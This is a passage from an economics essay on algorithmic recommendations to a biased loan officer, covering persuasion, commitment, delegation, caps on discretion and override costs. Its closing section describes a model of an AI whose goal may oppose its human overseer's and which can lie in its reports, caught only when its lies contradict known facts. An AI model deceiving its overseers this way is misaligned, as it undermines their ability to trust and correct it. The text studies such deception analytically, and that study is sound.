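This result depends on how strongly the officer reacts to the state. Suppose her ideal decision is $am + k$. A constant bias is the case $a = 1$, $k = b$. If $a$ is above 1, she wants a bigger difference between strong and weak applicants than the bank does. Her best response to a recommendation is $a\mu + k$, where $\mu = E[m \mid n]$. The algorithm's expected loss is then

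$$E[(a\mu + k - m)^2] = C - a(2-a)\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu),$$

where $C$ is the same for every recommendation rule. (The step uses the fact that $E[\mu m] = E[\mu^2]$.) The variance of $\mu$ is zero if the recommendations reveal nothing, and it is largest if they reveal everything. When $a$ lies between 0 and 2, the factor $a(2-a)$ is positive and the truth is best. When $a$ is above 2, concealing everything is best. At exactly 2, all rules do equally well.

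An officer with $a = 3$ and $k = -1$ agrees with the bank about an average applicant. For an applicant at 0.60, the algorithm's ideal decision is 0.60 and hers is 0.80. If she learns the truth, her decision is 0.20 too high for the algorithm. If she learns nothing, she decides 0.50, which is only 0.10 too low. For an applicant at a distance $d$ from the average, the error is $(a-1)d$ if she learns the truth and $d$ if she learns nothing. Over all applicants, the algorithm's loss is 0.333 if it tells her the truth and 0.083 if it stays silent. For an officer with $a = 1.5$ who also agrees about the average applicant, telling the truth reduces the loss from 0.083 to 0.021.

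Kamenica and Gentzkow derive this condition for a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a politician. However large the constant $k$ is, it doesn't affect the best rule, because the politician adds it whatever she learns. In their example, the lobbyist should pay for either a fully revealing study or no study at all. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if industries nevertheless pay for slanted studies, the audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyists may be unable to commit, or the preferences may differ from those in the example.

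*Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) describes the general trade-off. Giving a biased decision-maker more information leads to better-informed decisions but leaves the informing side with less control over her. If her bias is constant, there is no trade-off, because withholding information doesn't make her any less generous on average.

In the curved version of the model with $e^b = 2$, the officer's ideal never rises more than twice as fast as the state. Reporting the truth is again the best rule to commit to, and it reduces the algorithm's loss from about 0.043 in the three-cell equilibrium to 0.016. With $e^b = 3$, the officer would overreact to small differences among the weakest applicants, and the algorithm would do better to conceal some of those differences.

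### Does software commit?

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the decision-maker sees which rule the adviser has chosen, and that the adviser can't distort or hide the result. They list settings where this is roughly true. For example, researchers must register a clinical trial's design before they enrol patients, and a rating agency chooses a scoring procedure for hospitals. The scoring procedure is the closest of these to a lending tool.

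By the same reasoning, a bank's tool is committed to a fixed rule if an outside auditor has checked the code, the bank can't change it without notice, and the officers know what the scores mean. Unaudited code that never changes is close to being committed, since officers can learn from repayment records what its recommendations mean.

A bank acts like an uncommitted adviser if it quietly retrains its model, say, every month, on the officers' latest decisions to bring their decisions closer to its ideal. Each version of the code is a fixed rule, but the bank chooses it as a best response to how the officers currently behave. The algorithm that Xu and Dean describe, which learns about a particular person and adjusts its recommendations to her, is uncommitted in the same sense.

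Checking the code isn't enough if the bank controls what goes into it. Babichenko and colleagues mention a model by Lyu and Suen where the adviser can commit to a rule but not to feeding the true state into it. If the audited program just passes on its input, the audit doesn't stop the bank from entering 0.48 for an applicant whose chance is 0.60.

On the other hand, an auditor may not need to see the code. Kamenica and Lin discuss schools that fix in advance what share of students will get each grade. Suppose an auditor requires the tool's scores to have the same distribution as the true chances of repayment. To understate one applicant, the algorithm would then have to overstate another. If the officer takes each score at face value and adds her bias, the algorithm's loss is

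$$E[(n + b - m)^2] = b^2 + E[(n-m)^2],$$

because $n$ and $m$ have the same average. This is smallest when every score is true, so the algorithm no longer gains from misreporting. The difficulty is that the auditor has to know the true distribution, which moves when the economy does or when different people apply.

Reputation can also stand in for commitment. According to *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), earlier work shows that an adviser with a reputation to protect can get approximately the commitment payoff under some conditions, but typically can't in other models without commitment. A rough calculation with $b = 0.12$ suggests how strong the incentive to stay honest might be for a bank. If the bank secretly starts to understate every score by 0.12, it gains at most 0.0144 per case until the officers notice. If they then stop trusting exact scores and the two sides fall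 back to the two-cell equilibrium, the bank loses 0.0352 more per case than it did with honest scores. The bank therefore gains less than half as much from a year of undetected understating as it loses from a year of mistrust. The temptation to understate is greater if the officers need several years to notice, or if whoever retrains the model is accountable only for this year's results.

### Which objective should the owner give the algorithm?

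An owner that can't bind its algorithm to a rule may still be able to choose the algorithm's objective. Suppose the owner's ideal decision is $m$, as before, but it builds an algorithm whose ideal is $m + s$. The gap between the algorithm and the officer is then $b - s$, and this gap determines how much information gets through. The officer still adds $b$ to what she learns, so the owner loses $b^2$ plus the information loss for a bias of $b - s$. With $b = 0.12$:

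| Algorithm's ideal | Gap to the officer | Information loss | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m - 0.04$ | 0.16 | 0.0464 | 0.0608 |
| $m$ | 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| $m + 0.04$ | 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0407 |
| $m + 0.08$ | 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0276 |
| $m + 0.12$ | 0 | 0 | 0.0144 |

The owner best serves its own objective by giving the algorithm the officer's objective. Misreporting would not serve the officer's objective, so the officer can believe the algorithm's reports, and the owner gets the same result as if it had bound the algorithm to report the truth. A bank that built a stricter algorithm to offset its officers' generosity would increase its own loss.

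This works only if the officer knows the algorithm's objective, and the bank's claim that the tool is built around her preferences is itself cheap talk. However, a tool trained only to predict repayment would serve her just as well, because she can apply her preferences herself once she knows $m$. She can partly check whether she has such a tool, since about 70% of the applicants it scores at 0.70 should repay. A tool that understates will fail this test, but the test can't detect missing information, because a tool that scored everyone at the overall average would also pass. Still, the numbers support Cowgill and Stevenson's advice to keep predictions separate from preferences, even for an owner who cares only about its own objective.

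One objection is that the owner has given up on correcting the officer's bias. Suppose the officer wants terms 0.10 worse for one group of applicants because she is prejudiced. With two-cell recommendations, applicants at 0.35 and 0.97 both get 0.55, as in the earlier comparison of groups. With a truthful tool, the officer can apply her prejudice precisely, so the first gets 0.25 and the second 0.87. The strongest applicants are better off, some weaker ones are worse off, and the group's average is still 0.40.

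In this model, recommendations can't change the average decision of a strategic officer who knows the rule, because she undoes any correction. To change that average, the bank has to change her incentives or limit what she may decide.

That answer is less convincing for officers who react mechanically, since recommendations can correct them. A binding rule can deal with both kinds of officer at once. Suppose all officers have a bias of 0.12 and the bank publicly commits to subtracting 0.12 from every score, which would require scores below 0 for the weakest applicants. Strategic officers add the 0.12 back and decide as they would with true scores. Mechanical officers add only their bias to the score they see, so they end up at the bank's ideal. But if the bank can secretly change the amount it subtracts, strategic officers can no longer be sure what to add back.

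### Yes-or-no decisions

Many officers can only approve or refuse. Suppose again that all chances of repayment are equally likely. The algorithm's payoff from an approval is $m - 0.5$ and the officer's is $m - c$, and both get zero from a refusal. The algorithm's payoff is therefore highest when the officer approves only applicants with a chance of at least 0.5. An officer with $c = 0.3$ who knew each applicant's chance would approve anyone with a chance of at least 0.3. If she learns nothing, she approves everybody, because the average chance is 0.5, which is above her cutoff.

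Suppose the algorithm recommends refusal below 0.5 and approval above it. After "refuse", the officer with $c = 0.3$ expects an average chance of 0.25, which is below her threshold, so she refuses. After "approve", she expects 0.75 and approves. Each final decision matches the algorithm's ideal, so misreporting could not improve its outcome. This is therefore an equilibrium without any commitment, and the algorithm has full control.

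If the officer knew every applicant's chance, she would approve those between 0.3 and 0.5, a fifth of the total. But they get the same recommendation as the applicants below 0.3, whom she wants to refuse, and the average chance across both groups is too low for her to approve them all.

With $c = 0.2$ the same rule fails. The applicants it recommends refusing still average 0.25, which is now good enough for her, so she approves them anyway. A committed algorithm can get her to follow its recommendations again by recommending refusal only below 0.4. That group averages 0.2, so she is just willing to refuse them, and a slightly lower cutoff would make her strictly prefer to. The algorithm then has to recommend approval for applicants between 0.4 and 0.5, although refusing them would serve its objective better.

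Without commitment, the algorithm can't keep to the lower cutoff. Its best message for an applicant at 0.45 would be "refuse". The refused group would grow to include everyone below 0.5, so the officer would stop following the recommendation. The only outcome left is that she ignores the tool and approves everybody.

| What the officer learns | Approved, $c = 0.3$ | Payoffs (algorithm, officer) | Approved, $c = 0.2$ | Payoffs (algorithm, officer) |
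|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everyone | 0, 0.200 | Everyone | 0, 0.300 |
| The exact state | 0.3 and above | 0.105, 0.245 | 0.2 and above | 0.080, 0.320 |
| Best rule for the algorithm without commitment | 0.5 and above | 0.125, 0.225 | Everyone | 0, 0.300 |
| Best rule for the algorithm with commitment | 0.5 and above | 0.125, 0.225 | 0.4 and above | 0.120, 0.300 |

Unlike with a constant bias, the exact truth is never the algorithm's best rule here. With $c = 0.2$, the officer is also no better off with the committed tool than with no tool. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a customer likewise gains nothing when a seller decides how much the customer may learn about a product. A car dealer's best strategy might be to tell certain customers frankly that the car is not for them, so that the rest trust him just enough to buy. The dealer then keeps the whole benefit of the information.

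#### Why there is more room for control

An officer who sets an interest rate can add her bias, however small, to every decision, but one who can only approve or refuse cannot act on a mild disagreement. She follows the recommendation unless the average applicant in the group falls on the other side of her threshold. In this example, the algorithm has full control without commitment for any $c$ between 0.25 and 0.75.

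Her average decision is no longer fixed either. With $c = 0.3$, she approves 100% of applicants if she knows nothing, 70% if she knows everything and 50% if she follows the algorithm. When she can choose any number, increases and decreases in her decision cancel out. But a yes-or-no decision changes only when her belief crosses the threshold, so the increases and decreases need not cancel out.

Kamenica and Lin estimate how often an adviser gains nothing from commitment when there are finitely many states and decisions. With two possible decisions, many states and randomly chosen preferences, this happens in about a quarter of cases. These are nearly all cases like $c = 0.3$, where the decision-maker is willing to follow the adviser's ideal recommendations. On average, she must prefer approval in the cases where the adviser wants approval, and refusal in the cases where the adviser wants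 refusal. Each condition holds with probability one half. With three possible decisions, the share drops to 1 in 27. Real preferences aren't random, and a bank and its officer both prefer stronger applicants, so full control is probably more common in lending than these shares suggest.

#### What a committed rule looks like

Kamenica and Lin also show that, in nearly all such finite cases, commitment is valuable exactly when the best committed rule treats identical cases differently. Suppose a tool sorts applicants into four equally common grades, with repayment chances of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and $c = 0.2$. If it recommended refusing both of the lower grades, their average repayment chance would be 0.25, and the officer would approve them. The best committed rule refuses everyone in the lowest grade and a random three out of seven in the next, which lowers the average among those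 refused to 0.2 but gives applicants with identical files different answers.

With a continuous score, a cutoff at 0.4 gets the decision-maker to follow the recommendation without a lottery, so their test for the value of commitment doesn't apply. But a bank whose tool has only a few grades may have to choose between control and treating applicants with the same grade equally.

For the continuous tool, a cap on refusal recommendations could be enough to achieve commitment. If the bank may recommend refusal for no more than 40% of applicants, it will follow the committed rule and recommend refusing the weakest 40%, because refusing them serves its objective most. The officer can check the cap by counting recommendations, without waiting to see who repays.

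Choosing the objective works too, but the best choice differs from the one for a constant bias. Here the bank does better by moving the objective only part of the way towards the officer's. If it gave the algorithm the officer's own threshold of 0.2, the officer would learn which applicants meet it, and the bank would get 0.080. With a threshold of 0.4, the officer would follow the algorithm's recommendations even if it weren't bound to a fixed rule, and the bank would get 0.120.

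Control obtained in this way is fragile because the officer is only just willing to obey. If her threshold is actually 0.19, she overrides every refusal and the algorithm's payoff drops from 0.120 to zero. If the bank knows only that $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25, the best single cutoff is 0.30, which even the most generous officer will follow and which gives the bank 0.105. Any extra information also threatens this control. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a judge who is indifferent between two verdicts would benefit from even a little further investigation. Similarly, one encouraging detail from an interview could be enough for the loan officer to override a refusal.

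The officer may also suspect the bank of withholding results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies an adviser who can run more tests after the main one and disclose only the convenient results. The adviser still gets its full commitment payoff in every equilibrium, unless both the commitment payoff exceeds the full-disclosure payoff and the receiver is seriously unsure what else the adviser could test. With a constant bias, the best committed rule is full disclosure, so the first condition fails. It holds in the yes-or-no case with $c = 0.2$, where the bank gets 0.120 from commitment and 0.080 from full disclosure. This suggests that an officer who suspects the bank of running several models and showing her only one has more reason to worry when her decisions are yes-or-no.

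### When the algorithm narrows the options

In the settings so far, the decision-maker does best with an algorithm that shares her objective. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* describes an exception, in which an algorithm shortens a list of options and the person picks from what remains.

Suppose Alice is choosing among three routes, and her true order of preference is 1, 2, 3. She recognises this order 90% of the time, but 10% of the time she mistakes route 2 for the best. Choosing alone, she takes the best route 90% of the time. If an algorithm ranks the routes as she does and shows her the top two, she sees routes 1 and 2 and still takes the best one only 90% of the time. If the algorithm instead ranks route 3 above route 2, it shows her routes 1 and 3, which she never confuses, so she always takes the best route.

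The paper generalises this by comparing two algorithms that differ only in the order of two options. The person does better with the algorithm that ranks them in the wrong order if they are the two she values least, but worse if one of them is her favourite. When only her favourite has value to her, the best algorithm ranks it first and all the others in reverse order, so that the options she might mistake for it rarely appear on the list.

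Between these extremes, disagreement tends to help when she is reasonably accurate, the two options in the wrong order are well apart in her ranking, and another option is far more valuable than either of them. It does harm when she is very inaccurate or when the two misordered options are both close to the top.

The benefit depends on the assumption that the person makes mistakes about her own preferences. If Alice never confused routes 1 and 2, she would take route 1 from either list, and the misaligned algorithm would have no advantage. A simulation in the paper is consistent with this. It treats about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi as their true preferences, adds random errors to the simulated choices, and offers everyone the same three of five kinds. Once people are accurate enough, further accuracy reduces the share who are better off choosing from the three kinds than from all five.

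The algorithm in that paper doesn't choose its list strategically, and Alice infers nothing from which routes are missing. The algorithm can also remove options, which the bank's tool can't do.

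## When should the human keep the final say?

So far, the algorithm has had all the relevant information about each applicant. In that case, the bank can get its ideal decision every time by letting the algorithm decide without the officer. The bank has a reason to keep her involved only if she knows something that isn't in the file.

### What the officer's knowledge is worth to the bank

Suppose the bank's ideal decision is now $m + e$. The algorithm computes $m$ from the file as before, and the officer learns $e$ from an interview that the algorithm can't observe. The term $e$ has mean zero and variance $v$, and is unrelated to $m$. The officer's ideal decision is $m + e + b$.

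If the bank automates, its best decision is $m$, which misses its ideal by $e$, so it loses $v$ on average. If the officer decides, she chooses $E[m \mid n] + e + b$. Her decision includes the same $e$ as the bank's ideal, so the bank loses $b^2$ plus the information loss, as it did without the interview. The cells also stay the same, as in the earlier case where her information was unrelated to the file.

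The officer is therefore worth keeping if $v$ exceeds $b^2$ plus the information loss. At $b = 0.12$ this means a variance above 0.0496 with the two-cell recommendations, but only above 0.0144 if the recommendations are truthful and she can rely on them. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) shows how large a typical private fact has to be:

| Bias $b$ | Smallest useful standard deviation of $e$, best cheap-talk equilibrium | Smallest useful standard deviation of $e$, truthful recommendations |
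|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The human should keep the final say over truthful recommendations if what she learns in the interview is larger than her bias. The bar is higher when recommendations are strategic. At $b = 0.12$, the interview has to matter about three quarters as much as the whole file, since the standard deviation of $m$ is 0.29.

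A bank could easily draw the wrong conclusion from this. Suppose $v = 0.03$. The officers' decisions cost the bank 0.0496 per case and automated ones would cost 0.03, so a trial would favour automation. But if the officers could trust the tool, their decisions would cost only 0.0144. (The next section gives measured gains from automation in hotels.)

### Would the officer want to hand over?

The officer can make the same comparison from her side. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asks when someone who needs information should let a better-informed but biased party decide instead of asking for advice.

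We first set aside the officer's private fact. If she hands over the decisions, each one is $b$ below her ideal, and she loses $b^2$. If she keeps control, she corrects for the bias perfectly but has only vague recommendations to work with, so her loss equals the information loss.

The unequal lengths of the $N$ cells alone account for $b^2(N^2-1)/3$ of that loss. With two or more cells, this is at least $b^2$, her loss from handing over, so handing over is better for her whenever informative cheap talk is possible. At $b = 0.12$, she loses 0.0144 by handing over and 0.0352 by keeping control. For a bias between 0.25 and about 0.29, the recommendations carry no information, but she should still hand over because she would lose more, 0.0833, by deciding without information. For a larger bias, she should keep control and ignore the tool.

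Dessein also finds, more generally, that delegation beats communication unless the conflict is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that the bias distorts communication an order of magnitude more than it distorts the adviser's own decisions. At $b = 0.01$, the loss is 0.0033 under communication and 0.0001 when the adviser decides.

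Many descriptions of human oversight amount to giving the human a veto. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because an adviser who expects a veto will propose whatever is just acceptable, so the proposals follow the facts less closely.

The officer's private fact weakens the case for handing over, because the algorithm would decide without it. She then loses $v + b^2$ by handing over. At $b = 0.12$, with the two-cell recommendations:

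- If $v$ is below 0.0208, both she and the bank prefer automation.
- If $v$ is between 0.0208 and 0.0496, the bank wants to automate and she wants to keep control.
- If $v$ is above 0.0496, both want her to decide.

The middle range is always $2b^2$ wide, so a small bias leaves little room for disagreement. If the recommendations were truthful, she would lose nothing by keeping control and would never want to hand it over, but the bank would still automate if $v$ were below 0.0144.

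Handing over also loses its advantage when the decision is yes or no. The earlier officer, who has no private information, wants to approve anyone with a chance of at least 0.3, while the bank's cutoff is 0.5. She already follows every recommendation, so handing over changes nothing. If her cutoff were 0.2 instead, she would ignore the tool and approve everybody, for a payoff of 0.300, while handing over would give her 0.275.

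Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof list further exceptions to Dessein's result. Communication can do better than delegation if the size or direction of the conflict depends on what the adviser knows, if the adviser knows only part of what matters, or if advisers dislike lying. The first exception seems common in lending. An officer may agree with the bank about most applicants and disagree sharply about a few, and the algorithm can identify those few before she can.

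### Choosing who decides, case by case

A bank can automate some decisions and leave the rest to a person. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) works out when an owner should leave a case to a person, and what the algorithm should then reveal. It cites the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child maltreatment. Reports above certain scores go straight to an investigation, and a social worker decides on the rest.

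In the model, the state has two values, such as "will repay" and "will default", and the decision is yes or no. The owner and the decision-maker both see the algorithm's prediction. The owner then either decides or hands the case to the decision-maker, who also has a private signal. Each side has a cutoff, the chance of repayment at which it switches from refusing to approving. The disagreement interval is the range between the two cutoffs, where one side would approve and the other would refuse.

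Xu proves that handing over a case strictly benefits the owner only if the decision-maker's signal can move her estimate to either side of the disagreement interval but never into it. The owner would then agree with her decision whatever she learned.

Suppose the bank's cutoff is 0.50, the officer's is 0.35, and 70% of the time her interview correctly indicates whether the applicant will repay. The bank's payoff is the chance of repayment minus 0.5 if she approves the loan and zero if she refuses it.

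| Algorithm's prediction | Her estimate after a bad interview | Her estimate after a good interview | Bank's payoff if she decides | Bank's payoff if it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.44 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The bank should let her decide on the applicant at 0.40, because she would approve after a good interview and refuse after a bad one, as the bank would. It should decide on the applicant at 0.25 itself, because a good interview would raise her estimate to 0.44, which is enough for her to approve but not for the bank. At 0.60 she approves whatever happens in the interview, so it makes no difference who decides.

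The bank can do worse when its officer is better informed. If she learned nothing from her interviews, she would refuse the applicant at 0.25 and the bank would get zero. If the interviews are right 70% of the time, the bank gets −0.025. At 80%, a favorable interview raises her estimate to 0.57, which is high enough for both her and the bank to want to approve, and the bank gets 0.025. Her knowing more can hurt the bank only if it has to let her decide, rather than choosing case by case whether she does.

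#### When a more accurate algorithm makes things worse

Suppose half of all applicants repay. With no algorithm, the officer approves after good interviews and refuses after bad ones, and the bank gets 0.100 per applicant. The bank then introduces an accurate tool that gives a quarter of applicants a 0.20 chance of repaying and the rest a 0.60 chance. The bank refuses the first group itself and gets zero. It gets 0.100 per applicant from the second group, whether it or the officer decides. The average falls to 0.075 per applicant, so the tool has made the bank worse off, even though the bank is free to decide any case itself.

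The loss comes from the applicants at 0.60. The high rating makes the officer so confident that she approves them even after a bad interview, when the bank would rather refuse them. Before she had the tool, she acted on those interviews.

A less informative tool does better. Suppose it rates only a seventh of applicants at 0.20 and gives the other weak applicants the same rating as the strong ones, which lowers that rating to 0.55. After a bad interview, the officer's estimate is now 0.34, just below her cutoff, so she refuses. The bank gets 0.107 per applicant. In general, Xu finds that the most informative algorithm is best if its predictions are either too weak to sway the decision-maker or close to certain. Between these extremes, the best algorithm is often as precise as possible about one kind of case and vague by design about the other. The bank must be bound to such a rule, as in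 the previous section.

Xu warns that rules requiring a human in the loop or maximal accuracy can lower the quality of decisions. If the two cutoffs differ and the decision-maker's signal is imperfect, there are always some cases the owner should not hand over, and some situations where using no algorithm is better than using the most informative one. Xu's example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and which Xu models as a duty to delegate every case. That is a strong reading, since an overseer might only review decisions or stop the system. The propositions also show that harmful cases exist, but not how common they are. Xu measures quality by the owner's payoff, so a court that thought the officer's cutoff was fairer would judge quality differently.

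### Limits on discretion

The bank can let the officer decide within limits instead of choosing between her and the algorithm. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk trace the study of such limits to a 1984 paper by Bengt Holmström. The best limit is a single interval of permitted decisions when states are evenly spread, losses are squared and the bias is constant. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies an owner who commits to any set of permitted decisions, and shows that an interval remains best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

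In the interest-rate example with $b = 0.12$ and truthful recommendations, if the private fact $e$ is equally likely to take any value from −0.30 to 0.30, then $v = 0.03$. The officer wants to add $e + 0.12$ to the recommendation, which puts the decision anywhere from 0.18 below it to 0.42 above it. The bank's best limit is a cap of 0.18 above the recommendation, with no lower limit. The cap binds for the 40% of applicants whose $e$ is above 0.06. Their average $e$ is 0.18, so the capped decision matches what the bank wants for them on average. The cap reduces the bank's loss from 0.0144 to 0.0106.

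If the private fact is spread evenly over an interval of width $w$, and $w$ is at least $2b$, the best cap is $w/2 - b$ above the recommendation and the bank's loss is

$$b^2 - \frac{4b^3}{3w}.$$

The cap tightens as the officer's knowledge shrinks. It reaches zero at $w = 2b$, or equivalently $v = b^2/3$, which is 0.0048 at $b = 0.12$. At that point she can't raise anything and never wants to lower anything, so the bank might as well automate. Without a cap, the bank would have automated for any $v$ below 0.0144. A bank that considers only full discretion and full automation will therefore sometimes remove officers whose knowledge it could have used with a cap.

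The bank may not know which way an officer leans. Laussel and Long (2019) study a constitution that voters write before they know the preferences of the politician who will govern under it. They find that the constitution should set both a floor and a cap, and that the permitted range should be wider when the state of the world is more uncertain.

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove that any problem of limiting what someone may decide can be turned into an equivalent problem of limiting what they know, and vice versa, but the payoffs have to change. With the same payoffs, the results differ. Suppose an unbiased officer learns only whether the state is above 1/3. She chooses 2/3 if it is and 1/6 if it isn't, so her decision switches at 1/3. If she knows the exact state but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, she picks whichever is closer, so her decision switches at 5/12. Applicants between 1/3 and 5/12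 therefore get 2/3 in the first case and 1/6 in the second.

People seem to find it easier to set the right limits on a delegate's choices than to choose who should decide. In a laboratory experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, managers chose among three projects, and only their workers knew which was best. Managers and workers agreed in three of four possible states and wanted opposite things in the fourth. Managers could ask for advice or let the worker choose, and they could remove projects from the worker's list. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement is above 0.70, remove the one that is worst for her if it is between 0.52 and 0.70, and leave only one if it is lower.

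Managers who delegated set tighter limits when their interests differed more from the workers'. But the degree of conflict had no significant consistent effect on whether managers delegated, and they often kept authority and relied on the workers' advice. Keeping authority hurt them less than expected in theory, because the workers mostly told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when interests differed.

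### When overriding is costly

Organisations often let people override a recommendation but make doing so unpleasant, for example by asking for a written justification. Suppose any override adds a fixed amount $k$ to the officer's loss.

If she has no private information and the recommendation is truthful, overriding it moves the decision from $m$ to $m + b$ and reduces her loss by $b^2$. She obeys if $k$ is at least $b^2$, which is 0.0144 at $b = 0.12$. The bank then gets its ideal decision every time, and her average decision falls from 0.62 to 0.50. No recommendation rule could do this, because recommendations change only what she knows. The bank also doesn't need to commit to truthful recommendations, because it has no reason to misreport when she always obeys.

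Private information spoils this arrangement. She now saves $(e + b)^2$ by overriding, so with $k = 0.0144$ she complies whenever $e$ is between −0.24 and 0. Two applicants show what the cost does:

- At $e = -0.05$ she would have raised the decision by 0.07. The cost stops her, and the bank loses 0.0025 instead of 0.0144.
- At $e = -0.20$ she has learned something bad and would have lowered the decision by 0.08. The cost stops this too, and the bank loses 0.0400 instead of 0.0144.

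If $e$ is evenly spread and its range covers the whole band, the second kind of case outweighs the first. The bank loses 0.0192 on average for applicants in the band, compared with 0.0144 if the officer had overridden. She still raises decisions for everyone with a positive $e$, adding her full bias. The cost deters small overrides, and for a generous officer these include many of the cases where bad news has cancelled out most of her generosity.

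The next table compares the arrangements for the bank at $b = 0.12$, with private facts spread evenly over intervals of different widths. It leaves out the officer's own cost of overriding.

| Arrangement | Width 0.1 | Width 0.3 | Width 0.6 | Width 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0.0008 | 0.0075 | 0.0300 | 0.0833 |
| Officer decides, two-cell recommendations | 0.0496 | 0.0496 | 0.0496 | 0.0496 |
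| Officer decides, truthful recommendations | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| Truthful recommendations and the best cap | 0.0008 | 0.0067 | 0.0106 | 0.0121 |
| Truthful recommendations and an override cost of 0.0144 | 0.0076 | 0.0110 | 0.0163 | 0.0156 |

The override cost beats free discretion only when the officer knows little, and in those columns automation does better still. A cap does at least as well as every other option at every width, but to set it, the bank must know both the officer's bias and how much she is likely to learn.

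#### Penalties for being wrong against the advice

In practice, decision-makers are often penalized for an override only if it goes wrong. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice gets into trouble if the defendant commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. The decision-maker and the algorithm's designer want the same outcomes, but the decision-maker suffers an extra loss from a mistake made against the recommendation. This extra loss may come from fear of an audit or public criticism. It may also be psychological, if people treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains.

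Suppose lending to a defaulter and refusing a good applicant each cause a loss of 1, so a loan officer should approve if the chance of default is at most 1/2. Suppose she also bears a penalty of 1 when she overrides the algorithm and turns out to be wrong. If the algorithm recommends refusal, she then approves only if the chance of default is at most 1/3. If it recommends approval, she refuses only if the chance is above 2/3. She therefore follows the algorithm too often in both cases and uses less of what she knows.

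McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the model with two independent pieces of information, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. In loan terms, the algorithm sees one risk in the file, the officer sees another in the interview, and the applicant defaults if the two add up to at least 1. With the costs above, the share of wrong decisions is as follows. (The tool recommends approval when the risk in the file is below 1/2, or is silent when it falls in the middle third.)

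| Recommendations | No penalty | Extra penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Approve or refuse | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Approve, refuse or "don't know" | 8.3% | 9.0% |

Allowing the algorithm to answer "don't know" helps whether or not the officer faces a penalty for going against its advice, because three possible answers can convey more information than two. It helps more when there is a penalty, since the officer has no advice to contradict in the uncertain cases and can freely use what she learned in her interview. McLaughlin and Spiess also show that, under regularity conditions, the algorithm should give a recommendation less often if the penalty for going against it rises. If judges are afraid to go against a jail recommendation, for example, a court tool should recommend jail in fewer cases.

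When a tool shows a risk score, its designer may have no control over what people read as a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding some scores in borderline cases. This loses information, but those scores carry little, and a judge decides better when she doesn't feel pushed. Withholding scores helps only if the judge has useful private information. If she has none and is biased, she would follow her own preference when the score is missing.

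### Overriding to look skilled

Concern for their reputation can also lead people to override the algorithm too much. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who predicts which of two outcomes will occur. He has his own signal and sees the algorithm's. His signal is more accurate than the algorithm's if he is skilled and less accurate if he is unskilled. He knows whether he is skilled, but his manager doesn't. She sees the algorithm's signal, the worker's forecast and finally the outcome, and he wants her to think he is skilled.

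The firm would like skilled workers to report their own signals and unskilled ones to repeat the algorithm's. But if they did, only skilled workers would disagree with the algorithm, so any disagreement would prove skill. An unskilled worker would then gain by contradicting the algorithm regardless of his own signal. This efficient arrangement therefore can't be an equilibrium.

Weitzner shows that there is exactly one informative equilibrium. Skilled workers always report their own signals. When an unskilled worker's signal differs from the algorithm's, he follows the algorithm only some of the time, so an override no longer proves that a worker is skilled. In a numerical example, unskilled workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and skilled workers 62%, and the two kinds of worker are equally common. An unskilled worker then follows the algorithm in only about 1.5% of disagreements.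 The workers' forecasts are right 58.5% of the time with or without the algorithm, so the firm gains almost nothing by supplying it. The algorithm alone would be right more often, and efficient use of the same information would reach 61%.

Unskilled workers override the algorithm more often when it is less accurate, because overriding then does less damage to the forecast. Skilled workers also disagree more often with a less accurate algorithm, which makes disagreement look more like a sign of skill.

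This gives a fourth explanation for an override, besides a different preference, a misread probability and outside information. The unskilled worker's overrides rest on a real signal that is too weak to justify them, and they have no consistent direction. In principle, the firm could remove the motive by showing the algorithm's signal only to the worker, because the manager could not see who disagreed. But Weitzner points out that whoever maintains the algorithm will want to see its output, and that the firm would learn less about its workers. He also expects the problem to be small for frequent decisions, where the firm soon learns who is skilled. It would matter more for an occasional large investment than for a loan officer's decisions on hundreds of applicants a year.

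### When the algorithm's own aims are uncertain

So far, the officer has known the algorithm's objective, or at least the few objectives it might have. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an AI whose goal is either identical to the human's or the exact opposite. The human, whom they call the designer, decides which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating a patient is worth 0.

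The designer knows what share of patients in each group needs treatment. She doesn't know how other patient attributes, such as the timing of symptoms, relate to need, but she can give them to the AI, which reports the relationship. She then treats everyone whose reported chance of needing treatment is at least 1/2. A hostile AI can lie about the relationship, but she would catch a report that contradicts the shares she already knows.

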